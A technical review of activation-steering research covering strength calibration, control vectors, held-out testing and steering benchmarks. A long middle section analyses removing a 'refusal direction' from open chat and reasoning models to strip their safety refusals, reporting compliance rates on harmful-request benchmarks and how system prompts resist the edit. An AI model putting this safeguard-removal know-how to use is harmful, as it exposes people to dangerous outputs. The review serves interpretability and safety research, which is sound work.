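Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a simpler rule in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They steered GPT-4o along individual sparse-autoencoder features to find which ones control malicious behavior. For each feature, they used the highest strength that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent, and they plotted strength relative to the typical length of the activations at that layer.

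The rule makes comparisons of many features fairer because it adjusts each feature's strength to the same limit on incoherence. At one fixed strength, some features would look ineffective only because the strength was too low for them, and others would make the text incoherent. However, Wang and colleagues began by testing 1,000 candidate features at a single fixed strength, so they could have eliminated a feature that needs an unusually high strength.

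The limit is also needed because the behavior score in this study doesn't reflect incoherence. The researchers replaced incoherent replies with new samples before scoring misalignment, so they show up only in the incoherence rate and can't lower the score as they did in the sweep by Cao and colleagues.

The rule is much weaker than the frontier method for choosing a setting for actual use. In the invented table, it selects strength 2.0, where 9% of replies are incoherent, a rate few products could accept. The gain there is 12 points, compared with 14 at strength 1.5, because the rule maximizes strength and the effect peaks earlier. The rule also doesn't account for the possible loss of 9 points on HellaSwag.

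The two approaches can be combined. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* suggests first finding the highest strength before the output clearly degenerates, for instance because probability concentrates on a few tokens or the output no longer depends on the prompt. The next step is to search below that point for the strength that produces the most of the target concept while keeping the rise in loss within a budget. The first step takes little compute and avoids long capability tests at strengths that are obviously too high. The procedure doesn't include a retest on new data, and Raj's results at the 1-point budget are a good reason to add one.

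## Control directions, baselines and held-out tests

A gain that holds up when retested on new data is probably real, but the steering direction may not have caused it. Almost any large change to the activations disturbs a model, which may make it refuse less or agree less for reasons unrelated to the vector's meaning. Researchers check for this with control directions, vectors that should lack the target meaning. They also compare steering with simpler ways of getting the same behavior, such as asking for it in the prompt.

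### Three control directions

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If the random vector changes the behavior just as much, the effect doesn't depend on the steering vector's direction.

The second control is a vector built the same way as the steering vector, but with shuffled labels. The researcher takes the same pairs of examples, randomly swaps the "with the quality" and "without it" labels in about half of them, and averages the differences as before. If this vector works as well as the original, the effect came from the method or the type of text, not the labels.

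The third control is a random vector scaled until it changes next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does, measured by KL divergence. If it also changes the target behavior as much, general disturbance to the model is enough to explain the result.

Raj ran all three controls at the 109 settings that the frontier method selected, with 20 control vectors of each kind per setting. On new questions, real steering changed the target behavior by 12.4 points on average.

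| Control | Average gain from the control (points) | Settings where steering beat the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector, equal length | 0.1 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.1 | 79 of 109 |
| Random vector, equal KL divergence | 0.3 | 92 of 109 |

Steering counts as beating the controls if its gain exceeds the 97.5th percentile of the gains from the 20 control vectors. The controls had almost no effect on average, so neither the size of the steering vector nor the general disturbance to the model explains the gains. The shuffled-label control was much harder to beat than the others, and on Llama 3.1 steering beat it at only 17 of 32 settings. With 20 control vectors, the smallest p-value a setting can reach is 1/21, or about 0.05, so Raj treats the counts as descriptive.

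### Why equal length is not an equal dose

The idea of matching KL divergence comes from Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*. For a small push of strength c along a direction of length one, the divergence is roughly

KL ≈ ½·c²·F

where F measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to movement along that direction. Suppose F is 0.04 for the steering direction and 0.01 for a random one. At a strength of 2, the steering vector causes a KL divergence of 0.08 and the random vector only 0.02, although the two have equal length. The random vector needs a strength of 4 to catch up. A control of equal length can therefore lose simply because the model barely responds to it.

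Luo and colleagues set the strength of every vector, real or control, to produce a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts, without consulting the behavior scores. They then tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B on 128 questions, with 320 controls of each kind. One kind was a random mixture of the eight main directions in which the activations vary. The steering vector moved the score, which was the gap in log-odds between the two answers, by 4.23.

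| Control (320 vectors each) | Effect at the 95th percentile | Controls that beat steering | Corrected p-value | Cosine similarity to steering vector of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 25% |

The researchers had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so steering passed against the first two controls and failed against the third. A threshold this strict requires many controls. With 320 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321, which becomes 0.009 after correcting for three comparisons. With the 100 controls in their first attempt, the smallest possible corrected value was 3/101, or 0.03, so no vector could have passed.

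The random vectors made the model less sycophantic on this test, moving the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the steering effect. Raj's near-zero averages don't rule out a similar drift, because they combine settings that steer toward a behavior with settings that steer away from it, so a drift in one fixed direction would largely cancel out.

### What shuffling leaves behind

Luo and colleagues explain why shuffled labels are so hard to beat. Suppose every pair of examples gave exactly the same activation difference d. Flipping some of the signs and averaging would always give a multiple of d, so the "control" would be the steering vector or its reverse. Real pairs differ from one another, but the more consistently they point one way, the more of the steering vector survives the shuffle. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the part of the shuffled vector along the steering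 direction and the vector as a whole shrink at the same rate. The typical overlap is approximately

A = √(average of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(average of ‖dᵢ‖²)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the steering vector scaled to length one. A is 1 when all the differences lie along the same line and close to 0 when almost none of their length lies along the steering vector. It came to 0.61 in this experiment, and the measured spread (standard deviation) of the cosine similarities was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random vectors. All four shuffled vectors that beat the steering vector had cosine similarities to it between 0.80 and 0.93.

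Braun and colleagues found that consistent differences between pairs also predict reliable steering. The shuffled-label control will therefore tend to be hardest to beat for behaviors that steer well, and failing to beat it is weak evidence that a vector lacks the intended meaning. Luo and colleagues keep their negative verdict because the overlap doesn't invalidate the p-value, but they recommend publishing A and the cosine similarities alongside the p-value. Both can be computed with a few lines of linear algebra from activations the researcher already has.

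They also plotted the effect of all 960 controls against their cosine similarity to the steering vector. Vectors with a similarity of about 0.3 produced 73% of the steering vector's effect, and those at about 0.5 produced 85%. The exact reverse of the steering vector produced −92%, so direction matters, but many quite different directions produce most of the effect. This result covers one behavior at one layer of one model, and the researchers decided on the analysis after seeing the results. It does fit *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models (2026)*, which argues that behavior alone can't single out one steering vector. *Behavior Is Not Representation* reports that, across 950 concepts, the vectors with the largest behavioral effects were nearly at right angles to the sparse-autoencoder features for the same concepts. A vector that beats every control may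 therefore be a good tool for changing a behavior without being the model's own representation of it.

### A test with the roles reversed

Control directions can't show whether a vector produces the intended behavior or a cruder one that scores the same. A model that contradicts everybody will look less sycophantic on any test in which the user is always wrong. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. They tested two models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using two scoring methods for each. The vector improved the wrong-user score in all four cases, but in three of them it made the model do worse when the user was right. Only Qwen under one of the scoring methods looked like factual correction.

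The models' ranking reversed when three people rated written answers to the same facts. DeepSeek stated the correct fact to mistaken users 17 points more often and did no worse with users who were right, while Qwen's gain of 1.6 points was indistinguishable from zero. The same mismatch between scored options and free writing appeared with Gao and colleagues' published vectors.

The idea also works outside sycophancy. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models (2026)* takes edits meant to repair a model's reasoning and tests them on rules the model already handles correctly. The edits often pushed the model toward one answer label everywhere.

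### Why prompting and fine-tuning belong in the comparison

Suppose a steering vector beats every control but lowers the model's MMLU score by 3 points. Whether that is a good result depends on the alternatives. If adding one sentence to the prompt produces the same behavior without lowering the score, the vector may still interest researchers who study the model's internals, but few developers would have a reason to use it.

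Prompting is the natural first baseline because it needs no access to activations. Its main weakness is the lack of a numerical setting for strength, so a developer can't easily ask for 40% more formality. Fine-tuning, which trains the weights further, takes more work but is the usual choice for a lasting change. Both baselines also help show how hard the behavior is to change. A small gain from steering is more impressive if prompting and fine-tuning barely change the behavior, while a large gain means less if prompting can match it. Li and colleagues' truthfulness study included both a prompting baseline and random directions.

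### SteerScope: 23 methods and a prompt

The widest comparison so far is SteerScope, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues based on whole dose-response curves. It covers 23 methods on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Eight compute a direction or transformation without training, including difference-in-means and two methods that use sparse autoencoders. Others train the intervention on examples, or train a separate network to generate it from a description of the concept. The four baselines that do not intervene on activations are a prompt that another model writes for each concept, a fixed instruction, and two forms of fine-tuning.

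The targets are 500 concepts from a list of sparse-autoencoder features, and most methods learn each one from 72 pairs of responses. GPT-4o-mini scores how clearly a reply expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven of the 15 metrics measure side effects:

- relevance to the instruction and fluency, from the same judge
- MMLU, math problems, IFEval and a set of language-understanding tasks
- TruthfulQA and two measures of social bias
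- the rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests and the rate of refusals to harmless ones

The remaining three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues subtract the steered score from the unsteered one, flip the sign where lower is better, and divide by the metric's range. They average over concepts and then give the eleven metrics equal weight. A composite of 0.10 means the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges. This average can hide a concentrated failure. If a steered model gave unsafe replies to 55 more harmful requests in every 100 and nothing else changed, the composite would be 0.55/11 = 0.05, the same as if every metric had worsened by 5% of its range. Improvements also cancel losses. Five of the eleven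 metrics come from the probabilities of fixed answer options, which tend to miss damage to the model's writing.

On both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the model-written prompt also had a larger composite side effect. The strongest competitor was A-PSR, the method from *Steer Like the LLM*, which trains its intervention to imitate the effect of a prompt. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the small model and 1.30 on the large one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. It also beat prompting on the harmonic-mean score AxBench uses. Untrained methods, including difference-in-means, generally did worse than trained ones.

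The researchers checked whether this result depends on weighting the eleven metrics equally. They drew a million random sets of weights under each of three schemes and counted how often some other method or setting beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects.

| How they drew the weights | Prompt unbeaten, 2B model | Prompt unbeaten, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
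| Any weighting equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Mostly on a few metrics | 88.61% | 92.07% |

So the weighting hardly matters unless someone cares about only one or two of the metrics. But "unbeaten" means only that no rival was better on both counts at once, and a method with a much stronger effect that does slightly worse on the other count is unbeaten too. A developer who needs more of a concept than the prompt produces might reasonably pick A-PSR.

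The choice of targets also favors prompting, because instruction-tuned models are good at mentioning a topic when asked. They are much less likely to obey an instruction to stop refusing harmful requests, and no instruction can supply a fact the model doesn't know. I would not extend SteerScope's ranking to those behaviors without a separate test.

Prompting still did well even though the comparison favored steering in two other respects. Yang and colleagues tried up to 14 strengths for most activation methods but only one version of each prompt. Where they needed a single strength, they picked the one that scored best on the evaluation prompts themselves, which they acknowledge makes the results somewhat optimistic.

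The benchmark has its own control, a difference-in-means vector from a random split of the examples. On English prompts with the 9B model, this control raised the harmonic-mean score by 0.03, compared with 0.35 for real difference-in-means. Two published methods, Spherical Steering and AUSteer, did no better than the control. A poor choice of layer could be part of the reason, because Yang and colleagues steered single-layer methods at layer 20, where three other methods had already been trained.

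### The same vectors in other languages

Yang and colleagues then kept each method's strength fixed and gave the models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For the 2B model, the table shows changes on the 0-to-2 scale from the unsteered model in the same language. Each cell gives the English figure first, then the average of the other four languages.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Harmonic-mean gain kept |
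|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written prompt | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 | 92% |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08, 1.12 | 0.30, 0.47 | 0.03, 0.06 | 92% |
| HyperSteer (a network generates the vector) | 0.79, 0.80 | 0.34, 0.72 | 0.16, 0.45 | 57% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 | 46% |

The target effect mostly carried over, but the damage grew. For difference-in-means, concept expression rose by the same amount as in English, while the losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled. A researcher who checked only whether the vector still worked in Korean would have missed the added damage. Among the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare, relevance fell more outside English for 11 and fluency for 9. The 9B model was more robust, with difference-in-means keeping 88% of its gain and A-PSR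 keeping 96%, about the same as the prompt.

### One setting under stress

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding and colleagues test steering under conditions that a deployed system might face. They compare four ways of building a vector, including Contrastive Activation Addition and a form of Li and colleagues' truthfulness method, on eight behaviors in multiple-choice format. Each method uses one calibrated strength per model in every test. The stress tests add a role or a rule to the prompt, relabel the options from A and B to 1 and 2, translate the question into Chinese, or encode it in Base64, which represents text as strings of letters and digits. Another test rebuilds the vector from 5% to 15% of the examples.

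A method then has to pass three gates:

1. The average probability of the target answer is at least 0.70 and has risen by at least 0.15, accuracy has risen by at least 5 points, and the results vary little between inputs.
2. Accuracy on general benchmarks has fallen by no more than 2 points.
3. Under the worst stress test, the probability of the target answer is at least 80% of its value on ordinary prompts.

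The fixed strength was already a problem on ordinary prompts. On Llama 2 7B Chat, a method based on principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) lowered the probability of the target answer on the hallucination data from 0.59 to 0.36, when it was meant to raise it. Across the eight behaviors, it also lowered the model's score on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 20 points. Contrastive Activation Addition lowered the same model's scores by about 1 point or less on every benchmark.

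On the refusal data, Ding and colleagues report results for two methods on four models. All eight combinations of method and model failed the first gate. Contrastive Activation Addition passed the second gate on every model, but the truthfulness-style method never did. Only one combination passed the third gate.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, question in Base64 | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
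| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |

Gemma, the only model that passed, has nearly the lowest score under Base64. It retained the largest share because its score on the unencoded questions was the lowest. With two options, a model that can't read the question will score around 0.5, and all four models do. Models of this size probably can't decode Base64 well enough to answer, with or without steering. The retention formula can't distinguish this from a failure of steering, because it leaves out the unsteered model's score on the same encoded questions. The formula also makes the first and third gates nearly incompatible. A method that passes the first gate with 0.70 and falls to 0.5 under Base64 retains 71%, and so fails the third.

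The other stress tests are more informative, and they show smaller, less consistent effects. Adding a role to the prompt lowered Llama 2 7B's score on the hallucination data from 0.78 to 0.67 but raised the 13B model's score on refusal from 0.75 to 0.86. The benchmark shows that steering effects depend on the wording around the question, though it probably overstates how often they break down.

### Choosing on the test data

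A researcher may compute a steering direction at each layer and token position, try ten strengths at each, and report the best combination. If they use the same prompts to choose that combination and to measure its effect, part of the reported gain is luck.

Suppose none of 100 settings has any effect, the model shows the behavior half the time, and each test uses 100 prompts. Chance alone typically moves each score by about 5 points in either direction, so the best of 100 independent scores will on average be about 12.5 points too high, which would look like a publishable result. With 1,000 prompts per test, it will still be about 4 points too high on average. In practice, neighboring settings produce similar results on the same prompts, so the error is usually smaller, but you can't tell how much smaller from the winning score alone.

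Selection can also make an intervention look harmless. Arditi and colleagues picked their refusal direction partly for its small effect on other behavior. This is a sensible criterion, but the measure used to pick the direction can't also be independent evidence that its side effects are small.

A frozen test removes the bias by separating the choice from the report. Raj and Luo and colleagues follow much the same procedure:

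1. Divide the data into a part for building the vector, a part for choosing the layer and strength, and a part for the final test. Raj's sycophancy data split into 900, 300 and 300 questions.
2. Write down the measures, the thresholds and the number of control vectors before seeing any final results.
3. Fix the vector, layer and strength. Luo and colleagues also stored a digital fingerprint of every direction, so nobody could swap one later.
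4. Run the final test, with the strengths of the controls set by a rule that never consults the test scores.
5. Report the outcome, including failures, and do not go back to choose again.

Raj's gains in the target behavior hardly shrank between the second part and the third, presumably because he chose among few strengths and had hundreds of questions for most behaviors. But a final test from the same source as the tuning data is fairly easy to pass. Raj also built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. Among the settings that had worked in their own domain, the median kept only 46.5% of its gain.

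When a vector fails a frozen test, the test itself needs checking, because it may be too strict for any vector to pass. Luo and colleagues therefore ran their full procedure on a vector that should obviously work, one that makes a model continue in French after an English prompt. It passed on both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so a vector can pass their procedure.

They also repeated the anti-sycophancy experiment with new vectors and 1,024 new factual claims. In Qwen, steering still raised the log-odds of the correct answer, but the number of correct answers didn't rise detectably. DeepSeek's result didn't replicate, and in Gemma 3 27B steering lowered the log-odds.

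## Results for removing refusal

The standard example of a clean intervention is ablating one direction to stop a model from refusing. The evidence comes mainly from Arditi and colleagues' tests of 13 open chat models, spanning five families and 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

### Refusal and safety scores

The researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark covering ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a stock refusal phrase, and the safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2 classifies as safe. The unmodified models refused nearly every request. In Llama-3 8B, ablation lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. With 100 requests, the standard error of the 0.15 safety score is about 0.04.

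After ablation, Llama-3 8B probably fulfilled closer to 85% of the requests than 99%. The refusal score alone suggests that ablation turned 94 refusals into harmful answers, but the safety score shows that at least 14 replies contained neither a refusal phrase nor anything Llama Guard considered harmful. Arditi and colleagues found that some replies of this kind corrected a false claim in the request, and others gave useless instructions instead of dangerous ones. They also saw the reverse error, in which a reply included a refusal phrase and then the harmful content.

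Phrase matching would also mislead if the edit only stopped the model from writing refusal phrases. After ablation, Llama-3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when a user asked it to repeat one. This is a single demonstration, but it suggests that the edit did more than block certain words.

### With and without a system prompt

The main experiment used chat templates without a system prompt, which is the text a developer places before a conversation. A second test, on six of the models, included one. It used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and the benchmark's own classifier, which labels whether a reply carries out the request. The table shows the percentage of replies that did.

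| Model | Untouched, default system prompt | Ablated, no system prompt | Ablated, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 79.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 61.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 62.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 74.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 74.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 79.2 | 78.0 |

The default system prompt removed most of the effect in the Llama-2 models and almost none of it in the Qwen models. The wording of the prompts doesn't seem to explain most of this difference. Llama-2's prompt gives explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is one neutral sentence, but when Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's prompt to the ablated Qwen models, success fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% in the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the 14B model. They also ran both ablated 7B models under 12 different system prompts. Qwen averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation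 of 5.9 points, while Llama-2 averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3. They suggest that Llama-2 models may respond more strongly to system prompts in general.

They also argue that the figures without a system prompt are more relevant to misuse, because anyone who holds a model's weights can leave the prompt out. That is a fair point about security, but the lower figures with the prompt matter just as much for judging control over refusal, because Llama-2 still failed to comply with most requests after the direction was removed. On the same test, an attack that optimizes a string of text for each request succeeded against unmodified Llama-2 7B 34.5% of the time, more often than ablation did.

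### Capability scores

Arditi and colleagues ran six benchmarks on all 13 models before and after ablation. The table summarizes the scores, with changes in percentage points. ARC is the set of science questions also used in Raj's frontier method, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out which noun a pronoun refers to.

| Benchmark | Average change | Range across models | Models that scored lower |
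|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 | 9 of 13 |
| ARC | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 | 9 of 13 |
| GSM8K | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 | 10 of 13 |
| WinoGrande | −0.3 | −1.3 to +0.7 | 8 of 13 |
| HellaSwag, 400 questions | 0.0 | −2.5 to +3.2 | 7 of 13 |
| TruthfulQA | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 | 13 of 13 |

Outside TruthfulQA, most changes were indistinguishable from noise. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K and lost 2.0 points on MMLU, and Yi 34B, which lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande.

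For any one model, a result "within noise" is weak evidence that ablation did no harm, since the 99% interval for a test the size of GSM8K can extend more than 3 points either way. The 13 models together are stronger evidence. If ablation usually lowered GSM8K accuracy by 3 points, the average would show it, but without Qwen 7B the average loss is only 0.3 points.

The benchmarks used plain text without a chat template, following the convention of a public leaderboard at the time. Chat models normally receive input in their template, and they learn to refuse in chat, so these tests could have missed damage that appears only in conversation.

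TruthfulQA is the clear exception. Scores fell in all 13 models, which would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of happening if gains and losses were equally likely. The loss also shrank as model size increased in all five model families. For example, it fell from 4.6 points in the smallest Qwen model to 1.4 in the largest, and from 3.7 to 1.0 in Llama-2.

The researchers attribute the loss to TruthfulQA's questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, where a model's answer depends partly on its willingness to push back. In their example, the unmodified Llama-3 8B rejects the false premise of a conspiracy question, while the ablated model answers as if it were true. They note that earlier work found the same loss after removing refusal by fine-tuning, so it is probably not specific to ablation. Whether the loss counts as an off-target effect depends on the purpose. It would for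 a developer who wanted fewer refusals but the same resistance to false claims.

### Directions chosen for low damage

Before any of these tests, Arditi and colleagues discarded every candidate direction whose ablation produced a KL divergence of 0.1 or more on harmless prompts. Among the 13 directions they kept, the divergence ranged from 0.014 in Qwen 14B to 0.092 in Llama-2 13B. The limit is not especially strict, since Luo and colleagues applied their anti-sycophancy vector at a strength that produced a divergence of about 0.1, although they measured it on different prompts.

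The filter used 32 harmless prompts and checked only the first token of the reply, so the benchmark results still add information. They show that each model has at least one direction whose removal stops most refusals with few side effects. This probably doesn't hold for every direction that stops refusals, since side effects often more than doubled without this filter in experiments by Siu and colleagues. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof rather than a study of how best to extract the direction.

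### Ablation compared with subtraction

Researchers can also reduce refusal by subtracting the same vector from the activations instead of ablating its direction. The table compares these two interventions with fine-tuning on harmful replies, all in Llama-3 8B. The last three columns give cross-entropy loss on web text, on replies from the Alpaca instruction dataset, and on the unmodified model's replies to 100 harmless instructions.

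| Llama-3 8B | Refusal score | Safety score | Loss, web text | Loss, Alpaca replies | Loss, own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2.348 | 1.912 | 0.195 |
| Ablation | 0.01 | 0.15 | 2.362 | 1.944 | 0.213 |
| Subtraction | 0.01 | 0.16 | 2.469 | 1.912 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.382 | 1.626 | 0.273 |

Ablation and subtraction removed refusal about equally well, but subtraction raised the loss on the model's own replies much more. In one model, subtraction raised it by 0.246 and ablation by 0.018. Across all 13 models, the increase ranged from 0.102 to 0.599 with subtraction and from 0.003 to 0.068 with ablation.

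The Alpaca loss alone would have supported the opposite conclusion. Subtraction left it unchanged in Llama-3 8B and lowered it in Llama-3 70B and two of the Llama-2 models. Alpaca's replies are not in these models' own style, which can hide damage or even make it look like an improvement. Fine-tuning lowered the Alpaca loss much further, and the researchers suspect this is because the training replies, which came from another model, resembled Alpaca's.

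Their explanation for the difference is that subtraction pushes activations on harmless prompts far outside their normal region, while ablation removes only the small component those activations have along the direction.

The comparison favors ablation in two ways. The KL filter measured the effect of ablating each direction but not of subtracting it, so the chosen vectors had passed a harmlessness test only for ablation. The researchers also subtracted the vector at only one strength. If damage grows with the square of the strength when the strength is small, as theory predicts, subtracting half the vector might have done about a quarter of the damage and still stopped many refusals. The results therefore compare the methods at one setting each rather than across a range of strengths, but the gap is large enough that ablation would probably still do better in a fuller comparison.

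### Reasoning models

The 13 original models answer immediately, but reasoning models first write a long chain of thought. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) repeated the ablation on four open reasoning models. The newest two, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, came out in 2025.

Refusal is harder to locate in reasoning models because it can depend on what the model happens to write while reasoning. The researchers sampled many answers to each prompt and scored them from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a judge that gives 0 for a refusal and otherwise rates how specific and convincing the answer is. For a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the typical spread of scores for one prompt was 0.21, but it fell to 0.11 when all the answers followed the same chain of thought. Sampling a single reply per request, as in the original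 study, could therefore mislead readers about how often such a model refuses.

For the main test, Yamaguchi and colleagues used 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, with up to 25 answers to each. They tried two directions per model, one computed from activations at the end of the prompt and the other from activations during the reasoning. Answers that never finished scored 0.

| Model | Reasoning direction: average score | Unfinished | Prompt direction: average score | Unfinished |
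|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 0.89 | 2.6% | 0.29 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 0.71 | 2.4% | 0.82 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 2.7% | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.52 | 4.1% | 0.56 | 39.9% |

Ablation increased harmful compliance in every model, but neither direction worked best in all of them. The prompt direction scored low on the Llama model and middling on GPT-OSS, for different reasons. On the Llama model, almost every answer finished, so the intervention was too weak. On GPT-OSS, the answers that finished averaged about 0.94, so refusals had nearly disappeared, but 40% of the answers failed, some because the reasoning looped endlessly or turned to gibberish.

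On a larger set of 487 prompts, many of them borderline, the results look cleaner. With the reasoning direction, refusals fell from 93.4% to 3.5% in GPT-OSS and from 60.0% to 7.5% in Qwen3-8B. With the prompt direction, they fell to 7.0% in GPT-OSS, although that edit had left many answers unfinished on the smaller set. The scoring rule can hide such failures because it counts a refusal only when the average score over repeated answers is below 0.4. A prompt with 40% broken answers and 60% fully compliant ones averages 0.6, so it does not count as a refusal.

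General ability also declined more than in the original study. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), expert-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and hard reasoning puzzles (BBEH Mini). Scores fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5–30% of the starting value, so a model that began at 60% would end between 42% and 57%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its individual results are noisy, but the overall direction is consistent.

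Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal in reasoning models is harder to separate from general ability. That may be true, but the two studies also differ in method. Their benchmarks require much longer reasoning than the original study's, of which only GSM8K takes several steps. They also set no KL limit, so they may have accepted more damaging directions than the original filter would have allowed. They picked the layer that produced the most compliance while keeping most answers complete, and because they used some of the held-out test prompts to do this, their compliance scores may be slightly too high. Running the harder benchmarks on the 13 original models after ablation would show how much of the extra damage is specific to reasoning models.

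### Several directions with a shared component

Models decline requests for many reasons other than harm, such as missing information or a lack of ability. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal in Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Directions for the same type from different samples of prompts had a similarity of around 0.95 or more, so sampling error does not explain the differences between types.

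Adding each direction had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. On Gemma, all 11 directions raised refusals to 92–100% on prompts the model should refuse and 93–100% on harmless prompts. The steering was strong enough that the model refused almost everything, which leaves little room for the directions to differ, though the paper reports a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The directions did change the reasons the model gave for refusing. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made every Gemma refusal in a sample of 25 prompts cite the model's own limits. The direction for unqualified professional advice made every refusal cite safety or ethics.

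The directions differed much more clearly when ablated. The table shows the percentage of normally refused prompts, drawn from all the types, that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single type | 0.9 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| General safety refusals | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Most effective single type | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
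| One direction from a mix of all types | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The last row is consistent with refusal having several directions, and also with a single direction removing most refusals. If 11 directions of length one all had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to one another, each could consist of a shared part and an individual part at right angles to it, both of length 0.71. Averaging the 11 would largely cancel the individual parts, leaving a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the shared part. Joad and colleagues also infer a shared core, citing as support sparse-autoencoder features that recur across the refusal types.

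The figures for the general safety direction are harder to explain. Joad and colleagues write that safety-style refusals collapse once that direction is removed, but in this table removing it changed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma and 14.1% in Llama-3 8B. Arditi and colleagues had almost eliminated refusals in the same Llama model by removing a direction found using harmful prompts. The two studies used different test prompts, and Joad and colleagues scored refusals with a trained classifier that could catch those without stock phrases. Neither difference seems large enough to account for the whole gap, so the result for removing the safety direction alone needs replication.

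A stricter test supports the original finding for harmful requests. Using its coherence-gated score, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* finds that one direction is enough to remove safety refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Removing up to five directions at once brought little or no further improvement and began to damage coherence in Qwen. Several statistical methods for computing the direction worked about equally well. The study was small, with 50 requests per condition and three replies to each.

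In the same study, removing the safety direction had little effect when an instruction told the model to refuse everything, and even removing five directions computed for that kind of refusal did not reliably stop it. This does not clearly explain why a system prompt restored so much of Llama-2's resistance, because Llama-2's default prompt asks for safe answers rather than blanket refusal, and removing one direction was still enough in the two newer models when an instruction told them to refuse only harmful requests. The study did not test Llama-2, so the cause of its sensitivity to system prompts remains unknown.

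## Results for increasing truthfulness

Inference-time intervention, developed by Li and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to make a language model more truthful by steering. They measured its effect with TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The gains and drawbacks they reported depend heavily on TruthfulQA's criteria for a true answer.

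### What TruthfulQA counts as true

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether a model repeats false statements that it learned because people often write them. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues dropped every question that this model consistently got right, which left 437, and then used what they had learned to write 380 more. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

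An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as true. Lin and colleagues chose this rule partly because it is hard to establish whether a model "knows" an answer that it doesn't give. To catch evasive models, they added a second score for informativeness, which measures whether the answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

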